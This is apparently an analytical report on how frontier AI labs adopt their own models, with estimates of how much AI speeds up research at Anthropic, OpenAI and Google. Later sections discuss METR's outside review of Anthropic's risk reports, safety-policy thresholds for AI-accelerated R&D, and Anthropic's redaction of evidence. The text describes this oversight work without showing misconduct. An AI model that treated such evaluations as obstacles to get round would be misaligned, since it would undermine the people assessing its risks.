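Labs can also change the model to suit the work, whereas most users have to fit their work to the model. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) writes that academic scientists often feel a disconnect between what models can reportedly do and how they perform in the scientists' own work. Schwartz made progress by looking for "Claude-shaped" problems, meaning problems suited to current models, and built a toolkit for exact calculations around them. Claude then found uses for the toolkit in a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work toward questions they cared about.

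A lab that finds its model bad at, say, diagnosing failed training runs can turn past failures into exercises and train the next model on them. This works best where a computer can score the answer, as it can for much of AI engineering. It works less well for choosing which idea to pursue, because scoring the choice may take months and many other things will have changed by then.

Finally, a researcher at a lab can show a failure to the people who build the model. Developers often learn much less about outside users. To protect privacy, the researchers in the Anthropic and OpenAI studies of scientists relied on automatic labels instead of reading the conversations. A label such as "data cleaning" shows that someone tried to clean data with Claude, but not why an attempt failed. Outside users can send feedback, and large customers probably get more attention than the average scientist. But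 a colleague can also share the code and logs, which a customer's lawyers might forbid.

### What slows a lab down

Secrecy weakens several of these advantages. A manufacturer can hire a consultant to set up its agents or ask for help on public forums, but a lab's engineers can't post their training code to find out why an agent keeps misreading it. If the lab also keeps projects secret from its own staff, an agent that can search every team's experiments would give users access to work they aren't allowed to see. The lab then has to build finer permissions or give the agent less information, and either choice reduces or delays the benefit.

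Private code causes a related problem. Models learn to program largely from public examples, so their training includes little that resembles an unusual in-house system for running experiments. A lab could train a model on its private code, but it might not want to sell that model, since customers could extract some of what it had learned. The lab would then need a separate internal version, which would take compute and staff time to maintain and would go out of date with each release. Good documentation takes less compute and staff time, and it stays useful for longer.

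Limited compute is the handicap that frontier labs are least likely to share with other companies. A lab that runs more agents may have to run fewer experiments, whereas an insurance company that does so pays a larger bill. The lab's customers also compete for the same chips. For example, OpenAI's plan for academics had enrolled 20,000 researchers from 33 countries, according to 智东西, and the next round would offer free access to as many as 150,000.

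Rapid hiring keeps part of the workforce at the start of the learning curve. Suppose a lab doubles its staff every year, nobody leaves, and a new employee needs three months to learn how to use agents on the lab's systems. At any time, about 16% of the staff will still be learning. At a company growing by 10% a year, the figure is about 2%. But new employees have no old code or habits to give up, an advantage that also helped PyTorch spread.

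### Research or products

Competition gives labs a strong reason to speed up their research, but also a reason to put their best people on products. In October 2025 the forecasting company FutureSearch, which had contributed to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, assessed which incentive was prevailing. The scenario required at least one lab to devote most of its resources to AI for its own use. FutureSearch saw a heavy focus on faster research only at Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*.

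In FutureSearch's assessment, OpenAI had moved strongly toward consumers with its Sora video app and shopping features, and had built Codex, seemingly to compete with Claude Code. Google DeepMind still emphasized fundamental research and had always invested heavily in developers' productivity. FutureSearch thought xAI was probably not speeding up its research at all.

Later evidence supports the judgment about Anthropic. In September 2026, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is Anthropic's own measure, but it describes much deeper use than the short tasks most scientists delegate to AI.

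FutureSearch's assessment of OpenAI now looks too harsh. Lopopolo's team had started building its internal product with Codex weeks before FutureSearch wrote it. A product that competes with Claude Code can also speed up the company that makes it, so FutureSearch's division between products and research was never as clear for coding agents as for a video app. But the internal product was ordinary software, so it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research became.

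Google's adoption is harder to judge. It has released data, which Naam used, on how its models handle real internal work, but *AI in Science* covers scientists in general and gives no speedup for Google's own AI research. Neither company has published as much detail as Anthropic, and a lab that publishes less may be adopting AI more slowly or may just be more discreet.

### Which delays carry over

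Frontier labs should avoid most of the delays that customers face. Their staff don't have to wait for a release or a contract, and AI researchers don't need to be persuaded that the technology works. The long wait for old equipment to wear out slowed the adoption of electric motors, but labs face little comparable delay. Most AI researchers also do little physical work, which takes up about 40% of researchers' time in biology, chemistry and materials science, according to Radar Digital.

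Frontier labs will probably still face the delays that come from using an unreliable assistant. In interviews behind Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide*, 91% of scientists wanted more AI in their research and 79% named trust and reliability as the main barrier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a product that promises traceable results, but the finding fits the complaints about checking in OpenAI's survey. Working at the company that trained the model doesn't make a wrong result easier to spot. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. An AI lab that generates ideas faster than it can test them will have the same problem, but the shortage will be of chips rather than laboratory benches.

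Reorganization should take less time at a lab than at an old manufacturer, but it won't be instant, and security may take longer than almost anywhere else. Being first is also a disadvantage. A company that adopts a model six months after its release can read other people's guides, copy their scaffolds and avoid the tasks at which the model is known to fail. The lab's own staff have to discover all this themselves, and they have usually moved on to another model by the time the guides are written.

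## Uneven use of AI among researchers and teams inside labs

People at the same frontier lab can get very different amounts of help from the same models. Lab-wide averages don't show these differences, which matter because most projects depend on several people, and whoever gains least from AI can delay the others.

### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

The most detailed public study of these differences dates from August 2025, when Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. Anthropic published the results that December. The best models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the figures describe staff working with much weaker tools than they have now.

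On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. Greater use could explain most of the increase in productivity gains. If the gain had grown in proportion to use, it would have risen by 22 percentage points, about three-quarters of the reported 30-point increase.

About 14% of respondents said Claude had more than doubled their productivity, far above the average gain, so the other 86% can't have averaged a gain of more than about 42%. People who used Claude more also tended to report larger gains, but this doesn't show that using it more would have helped everyone else, because people whose work suits Claude have good reason to use it more.

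Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* may also have missed differences among the heaviest users, because it offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points up to 100% and a single option for anything higher. Someone who was 2.1 times as productive and someone who was 10 times as productive would have given the same answer. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a summary of an Anthropic system card, the report that accompanies a new model, in which power users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times. For the mean to be that high, the upper half must have averaged more than 4 times. wunan suspects the numbers are inflated.

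Even frequent users supervised Claude closely. More than half of the respondents to the August survey said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work, although some may have taken this to mean work that needs no checking and others work that needs a little. Some people also lost time using Claude, which they attributed to cleaning up its code or having to understand code they hadn't written. A few chose to spend longer because Claude helped them test more thoroughly or persist with problems they would once have abandoned.

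Use varied by task and team. Every day, 55% of respondents used Claude for debugging and 37% used it to build new features. They used it much less for high-level design and planning, where they also reported the smallest gains. Building new features made up 55% of the pretraining team's Claude Code use, much of it to run extra experiments. The security team used it mostly to understand existing code. The team data describe what each team used Claude for, and Anthropic did not publish productivity gains by team.

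The sample probably exaggerates the differences somewhat. About half of the answers came from posts in internal chat channels and the rest from messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. Enthusiasts and critics were probably more likely to respond than people with no strong opinion. Respondents also gave their names, which may have encouraged them to praise their employer's product.

### Evidence from 2026

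OpenAI has since published better data on how much its staff use agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that almost everyone at the company used Codex each week, but in very different amounts. On June 11, 2026, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, which requires running several agents in parallel. In the preceding week, 11% of employees never ran more than one agent at a time, while 29% at some point ran five or more at once.

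OpenAI sets no limit on how much its staff can use AI, so quotas can't explain this range. Among the heaviest users, at the 99th percentile, runtime rose by nearly 88% in about two months, from roughly 38 hours a day to 71. Lighter users' runtime grew by a larger percentage, but the difference in hours between them and the heaviest users still widened.

AI use also grew at different rates across departments. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, the median person's output of tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces) rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal.

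Token counts are a poor measure of useful work, as Meta's experience shows. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, an employee ranked more than 85,000 colleagues, who used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user consumed 281 billion, about 400 times the average of roughly 700 million. But some employees left agents running for hours to raise their rank. Neither the chief executive nor the chief technology officer was in the top 250 (Fortune, 2026).

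Companies may encourage this behavior by treating AI use as a goal. Meta told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation the following year, according to Fortune. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect performance reviews, but some worried that managers were watching it anyway. Heavy use could therefore reflect employees' ambition or anxiety as much as any benefit they get from the tools.

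Google seems to have the widest differences in access. In The Star's *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), former employees say that the company bars most staff from rival tools such as Claude Code for security reasons, while some DeepMind teams, including ones working on Gemini, use Claude Code. Other engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all. One former employee said that Google considers AI use in performance reviews, but that there often isn't enough computing power for engineers who try to use its internal tools.

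These accounts are anonymous, and a Google spokesperson described "tremendous adoption" of the internal tools. The programmer Steve Yegge also relayed a friend's claim that AI use at Google was no more advanced than elsewhere, which Google DeepMind's chief executive publicly disputed, according to *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back on claim*. Android Authority (2026) reports that Google used AI for about half of its code in February, but this company-wide average doesn't settle the dispute because it covers many product engineers as well as AI researchers.

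Anthropic has published less about individual differences in 2026. In June, the company said that "a significant fraction" of its technical staff did their core work several times faster with AI. One employee had not written any code by hand for about five months. A large group may have had smaller gains, but the company gave no figures for them.

### Why some people use AI less

The type of task explains much of the difference. The engineers and researchers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 liked to delegate work that was easy to check and work that was separate from the rest of a project. One sent throwaway research code straight to Claude but personally handled anything conceptually difficult. Another didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than 10 minutes. A third said the biggest obstacle was the "cold start problem", because Claude didn't know how the team's code worked and explaining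 it took longer than doing the task.

Seniority has mixed effects. Experts have less time to save on familiar tasks and may insist on higher standards. Former Google employees told The Star that AI researchers who wanted to move fast clashed with senior engineers who had exacting standards for code. But experts are better at spotting a bad suggestion. A security engineer at Anthropic recognized that one of Claude's proposals was clever but dangerous, which someone less experienced might have missed. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's share of AI use among OpenAI's business customers was rising at every level of seniority.

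Some people use AI less because they enjoy doing the work themselves. One Anthropic employee said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Others occasionally worked without it to keep their skills sharp. People also made most decisions about design and strategy themselves, since these call for research judgment. That was already changing in 2025, when design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use at Anthropic in six months.

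Early failures can put people off a tool that would have helped them. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of a certain kind of task, often enough to be worth using. If successes are independent, 16% of the people who try it will see it fail on their first two tries. Those who then give up won't find out that they were unlucky, or that the next model is better. None of these studies measures how often people give up for this reason.

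Teams also differ in how much they can learn from each other. At OpenAI, 96% of active Codex users used at least one skill, a set of instructions that one person can write and others can reuse. Sharing is harder when projects are secret, because an agent's instructions may reveal what the project is about. A team's existing systems matter too. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, which draws on 1,110 written answers from Google engineers, warns that a team with fragmented tools or fragile infrastructure will only produce technical debt faster with AI.

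### How unequal gains combine

Suppose 30% of a lab's staff work three times as fast with AI, 40% work 1.5 times as fast and 30% gain nothing. If they all work independently, the lab's output is

0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8

times what it was. This average treats everyone's work as equally valuable. If the fastest group used to produce half of the lab's useful results and the other two groups a quarter each, output would rise to about 2.1 times.

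The gain is smaller if every project must pass through all three groups in sequence. Suppose a project used to take 30 days in the first group, 40 in the second and 30 in the third. With AI, these steps take 10, 27 and 30 days, so the project takes 67 days instead of 100 and finishes 1.5 times as fast, provided it never has to wait.

If a lab's projects pass through three groups and AI speeds up only the first two, a project that reaches the third group will usually have to wait when many others are under way. If the third group was already fully busy before AI, it can't handle any more projects than before. The other groups can send it work faster, but the extra work joins a queue, and the lab completes no more projects a month.

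| How the work is organized | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone works independently | 1.8 times the output |
| One project in sequence, with no waiting | Finished 1.5 times as fast |
| Many projects in sequence, all groups fully busy | No more finished per month |
| The same, after moving staff to the slowest step | 1.5 times as many finished per month |

To get the result in the last row, a lab with 100 staff would move 15 of the 30 people in the first group to the third. This assumes that they can do the new job and that AI helps them no more with it than it helps their new colleagues. If they stayed three times as fast at any job, and everyone else kept their gain, the lab could in principle become 1.8 times as fast.

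Which group it is most useful to help also depends on how the work is organized. In a lab where people work independently, raising the slowest group's speedup from 1 to 1.5 times would increase output by only 8%. In a lab where each project passes through the groups in sequence and all groups are busy, the same change would increase the number of finished projects by 50%. Doubling the fastest group's speed again would greatly help the first lab but wouldn't let the second finish any more projects.

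Real labs fall in between, since people can start other projects while they wait and some projects need only one group. Still, a queue at the slowest step may be one reason METR found that Anthropic's overall progress had only about doubled, while the median researcher in the company's March poll reported a fourfold gain.

### Whether the gaps will close

Some gaps inside labs have closed quickly. By December 2025, the average engineer at OpenAI was using Codex for most of their AI work, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. In those departments, its share of AI use rose to about 20% by early April and then to 75% within a month. The company was running training sessions at the time, and people also copied colleagues. In a discussion hosted by OpenAI, Johnston credited a co-author with getting their own team to use Codex in new ways.

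People converged on the same tool, but we can infer little from this about how much it helped them. Over roughly the same period, the median researcher's token output grew more than four times as much as the median legal employee's. Legal staff may still be learning, or their work may include fewer tasks that an agent can do unattended for hours.

Practice will not remove differences of the second kind, although a better model could reduce them. A lag that closes for each model can also return with the next one. If the best users adopt each new model at once and everyone else takes several months, everyone else will always be a model or more behind.

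To tell a lag from a real difference between jobs, a lab would need to compare several people on the same kinds of task and each person on several kinds. A simple model of the gain g is

log g = μ + a + b + ε

where μ is the average, a is the effect of the person, b is the effect of the type of task, and ε is random variation. If b accounts for most of the spread, AI helps some jobs more than others. If a accounts for most of it, and the differences shrink as people gain experience with the same model, the spread is largely an adoption lag. Lasting differences in a would suggest that some people are simply better at working with AI.

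TFD's reanalysis of METR's second developer experiment found signs that AI saved more time on tasks where developers had expected it to help. It also estimated a 25% speedup for the developer who gained most, compared with 6% overall. The 25% figure may partly reflect luck, since it is the highest of many noisy estimates. But METR says the experiment probably missed the most active adopters, so the full range of speedups could be wider.

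Surveys alone won't be enough to compare teams' gains from AI, because people interpret the questions differently. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. If one team reports speed and another reports value, their gains will appear different even when they are the same.

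Activity logs could help a lab see whether its light users of AI are catching up. In its study of staff transcripts, METR estimated how long a person's tasks would have taken without AI and divided that by the time they actually spent, which it measured by counting the 10-minute windows in which they typed a message. It calculated this ratio for each person and day. A lab using the same method would still have to estimate the time without AI, and it would need to compare similar tasks.

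Researchers who change teams provide another test of whether gains from AI depend on the job or the person. If a researcher's gain falls to the new team's average after a move, the job probably determines it, but if the gain stays the same, it probably comes from the researcher's own skill. A lab could also pair randomly chosen light users with heavy users for a few weeks and compare them with light users who weren't paired. OpenAI's training sessions came close to this, but they were part of a company-wide push, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

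## The gap between individual and company-wide speedup at Anthropic

Figures for how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic range from about 2 times to about 12 times.

| Figure | Date | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Anthropic |
| About 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic |
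| About 4 times | March 2026 | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Anthropic |
| About 12 times | Fall 2026 | Uplift that staff informally report from internal models | Cotra |
| About 2 times | October 2026 | Pace of model improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR |

Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of speed, because Claude could write 80% of the code without the total rising. But the eightfold increase in code provides a rough check on that share. If people still wrote 20% of eight times as much code, they would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before, which is hard to believe when engineers now mostly direct and review Claude. At a share of 90%, they would be writing 0.8 times as much, so the true share is probably closer to 90%.

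### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The twofold figure comes from the most thorough outside study of a frontier lab so far. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

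METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last estimate may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

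Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well. If so, part of the apparent doubling came from a single jump that may not recur.

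### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

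*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that is still active, proposes a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because agents were too weak then. Anthropic's models went through a similar change about a year later, so perhaps Anthropic was just late to get the same benefit from reasoning.

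METR and nostalgebraist could both be right about late 2025, but they differ over why the faster pace has lasted. According to nostalgebraist, the faster pace at OpenAI also stayed roughly steady after the initial change, so persistence alone is not evidence that AI is the cause. METR has other reasons for its view, but Anthropic redacted them.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

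Bot Mutiny reports further weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. That check could have tested whether progress sped up because Anthropic moved compute toward capabilities, rather than because AI helped. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but it does use free tokens from them. It also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

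### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its work rose over 2026. In April, the company said the effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and that AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgment. In its August risk report, it said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

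The private version of the August report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

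The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling in the speed of capabilities progress. As Cotra explains, Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed their early warning threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it might be about to reach the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

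Few outsiders expected the pace to double this soon. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### From eight times the code to a smaller speedup

A doubling in overall progress may look disappointing beside an eightfold rise in code. Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to work out what the extra code implies for research. The simplest one is

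U = M^β

where U is researcher uplift, M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If coding took half their time, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the research output. This assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22.

That formula fixes how easily extra code can replace other work, so Kwa repeated the calculation for different values of the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, more code helps little without more thinking and planning, but when σ is high, it can substitute for much of that other work.

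| σ | Coding uplift needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because researchers shift their time. If code is a poor substitute, they spend less time coding and put the time they save into other work, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speedup is enough to explain the same output.

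The table is also evidence against a strict bottleneck outside coding. Kwa finds it reasonable to assume that coding uplift is below 23x and that staff still spend more than 17% of their time coding. If both are true, σ is at least 0.5. This argument works only if researchers wrote the extra code because it was useful.

Research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, which gives labor an exponent of 0.55, to convert an uplift of 2.83 into an R&D speedup of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, with compute unchanged. Doubling the speed of R&D would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

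Even 1.77 may be too high for overall progress, because Greenblatt's formula covers only software. If training compute contributes half of normal progress, as Cotra assumes, and keeps growing at its old rate, the overall speedup is the average of 1 and the software speedup.

| Starting point | Researcher uplift | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's estimate from code | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
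| March poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Informal reports in the fall | 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

All of these overall figures would be somewhat lower if good ideas are getting harder to find. Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company are much more consistent than they appear. If AI alone has multiplied the overall pace by 1.8, as METR's guess of 80% implies, the same arithmetic requires a researcher uplift of about 5.7, which is between the figures from the March poll and the later reports.

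### Why the extra code may be worth less

Kwa's result depends on new code being as useful, line for line, as old code, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

Code written with AI may take more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the 10 developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold.

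Longer code probably doesn't explain most of the rise in output per contributor at Anthropic. Output was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Most of the code was already AI-written in the first of those quarters, and Kwa has the impression that newer models don't write much wordier code.

Some of the code may do something new but unimportant. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a rewrite of a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People would never have written these by hand, but they still have some value. If a sensible person does a job only because AI makes it 25 times faster, the job should be worth at least 1/25 as much as ordinary work that takes the same time by hand.

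AI may also speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa modeled this by giving high-stakes code a much smaller speedup. If low-stakes code used to take between 30% and 90% of coding time, researcher uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Also allowing for longer code lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

The hardest objection to test is that researchers may not divide their time in the way that produces the most research. All of Kwa's models assume that they do. Writing code with an agent can be fun, and a company may encourage it. The developers in METR's first trial used AI even when it slowed them down. If Anthropic's researchers write code partly because they enjoy it, the volume of code reflects their preferences as well as its usefulness.

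Kwa still thinks that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Even moderate amounts of padding and low-value code would lower the estimate considerably, because their effects multiply. If AI code were 1.5 times as long and half of it had almost no value, the eightfold increase in code would be about a 2.7-fold increase in useful code, and the simple model would give an uplift of only 1.6.

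### What staff estimates can show

Asking researchers directly avoids the problem of counting code, but METR found serious faults in how Anthropic surveyed its staff. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Besides the small sample, framing and coarse answer options mentioned at the start, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

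METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of Anthropic's case rested on non-public material, including internal evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration, so readers of the report couldn't check that material either.

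The separate March poll of 130 people asked a better question. It asked about output on projects that respondents would have been working on regardless, which should exclude most of the low-value extras. Anthropic still expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than the median answer of 4.

People could still mean different things by "4 times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test, which is whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring. Greenblatt, who proposed the test, thought AI was very unlikely to be that useful. Cotra interprets a tenfold uplift in the same way, as every researcher living through ten days for each day outside.

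Someone who runs 12 agents at once might instead report a twelvefold gain because the agents do the work of 12 assistants. Having 12 assistants is worth less than working 12 times as fast, since assistants need instructions and get in each other's way. It is unclear which of these meanings applies to the informal reports of a twelvefold gain, so they are weak evidence, even though the number is close to the tenfold uplift that Cotra calculated separately.

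METR surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported smaller gains. They estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work in March 2026, and they expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 by March 2027. Anthropic's staff put their gain at 4 times in March 2026, but they had a better model than most of METR's respondents and were asked about output rather than value.

### How much of the gap is an adoption lag

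Eight times as much code can produce only a small overall speedup, even without any adoption lag. Each row below applies one of the adjustments already described.

| Adjustment | Remaining multiple |
|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 |
| Coding was half of the work | 2.1 |
| Experiments also need compute | 1.5 |
| Training compute contributes half of progress | 1.25 |

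Only the adjustment for longer code corrects a measurement error. The others reflect bottlenecks, not lags. The third row could still include a lag, because researchers may not yet have learned to use AI for planning or interpreting results.

The final figure, 1.25, is well below the 1.8 that METR's judgment implies. For code alone to produce 1.8, contributors would need to write about 32 times as much code as before, even if every line were as useful as the old ones. Kwa estimated that code output might have passed 10 times its earlier level by the end of June, so it probably did not come close to 32 times by October. Either AI now helps a great deal with work other than coding, or less of the acceleration is due to AI than METR thinks. In both cases, the company's progress is faster than the code figures predict, which is the opposite of what a long adoption lag would produce.

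The dates give more direct evidence about lags. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and code output began to climb that year. By the last quarter, output had reached 2.5 times its old level, and most of the later growth came in 2026. That could reflect a year of learning, but Claude also got much better. Its speedup on the training-code test rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026.

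Staff do seem to have taken time to get the most from existing models. They received Mythos Preview on February 24, so they had it for only 36 of the 90 days in the first quarter of 2026. If output had stayed at 2.5 times until then, it would have had to average almost 11 times for the rest of the quarter to produce the reported 5.8. The average for the following quarter was only 8, so output must have been rising before Mythos arrived. Kwa thinks staff probably already had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in late 2025, in which case some of the increase came from using the same models better. The delay would be a few months at most and possibly less, because output may already have been well above 2.5 times by the end of December.

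A lag can't explain why model improvement sped up when it did. METR dates the change to October 2025, the start of the quarter in which code output averaged 2.5 times its old level. By the method in the earlier table, that increase implies an overall speedup of only about 1.1. Models released that autumn also drew on research from earlier months, when staff were writing even less code. Coding agents would have had to speed up model improvement before most of the increase in code output, so METR and nostalgebraist have good reason to look for other causes in that period.

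The delay between a discovery and a finished model could matter more in 2026. dprkay expects a fairly long wait between a model's arrival and its effect on later models. If faster research takes six months to show up in benchmark scores, the models METR examined in October would reflect April's uplift, which staff reported as around 4 times, rather than the 12 times they report now. The earlier table gives an overall pace of 1.6 for an uplift of 4, which is close to 1.8. Practice with AI tools would do little to shorten this delay, since much of it is the time needed to train a model.

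If the 12-times figure is roughly right and the delay is real, Anthropic's models should improve even faster in the first half of 2027, even if its staff don't get better at using AI. If the pace stays near 2 times, either the staff estimates are too high or a bottleneck that METR did not foresee is offsetting the gains.

For now, most of the gap between the individual figures and the company's twofold gain seems to come from differences in what they measure and from the need for compute. The only signs of an adoption lag are in a few months of the growth in code output.

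### Measurements that could separate the causes

In their paper on measuring the automation of AI research, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track several things besides benchmark scores. Two would help here: how researchers divide their time, and what share of a lab's research spending goes to capital such as compute rather than to staff.

Time records would immediately improve Kwa's estimate. If Anthropic's researchers now spend 20% of their time coding, code is a poor substitute for their other work, and something like planning or review is limiting their output. If they spend 80%, it is a good substitute. The records would also help identify an adoption lag, because hours spent learning tools and setting up agents should fall as people gain experience with a given model, while hours spent waiting for experiments should not.

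Spending data would help show whether compute is becoming the main constraint. If a lab's wage bill stays the same while it spends far more on chips for experiments, and progress speeds up in step with that spending, then compute was probably limiting research, and better training for staff would have made little difference. But a lab might also buy chips because agents have made each experiment more useful, so anyone interpreting the spending share would also need the time records and the amount of compute that agents use.

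Neither measure corrects for code that is longer than necessary or unimportant. A lab could estimate the excess length by having an AI model shorten samples of old and new code as much as possible without changing what they do, then comparing how much of each remains. Judging whether the code was worth writing is harder, and would probably require researchers to record, some months later, which projects changed a model or a decision.

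## How forecasts of AI progress treat adoption lags

To predict when AI will automate AI research, forecasters have to estimate how much an AI system's abilities will speed up progress. Time spent on learning, permissions and reorganization could delay that speedup. The main forecasting models either leave this time out or include it in another number.

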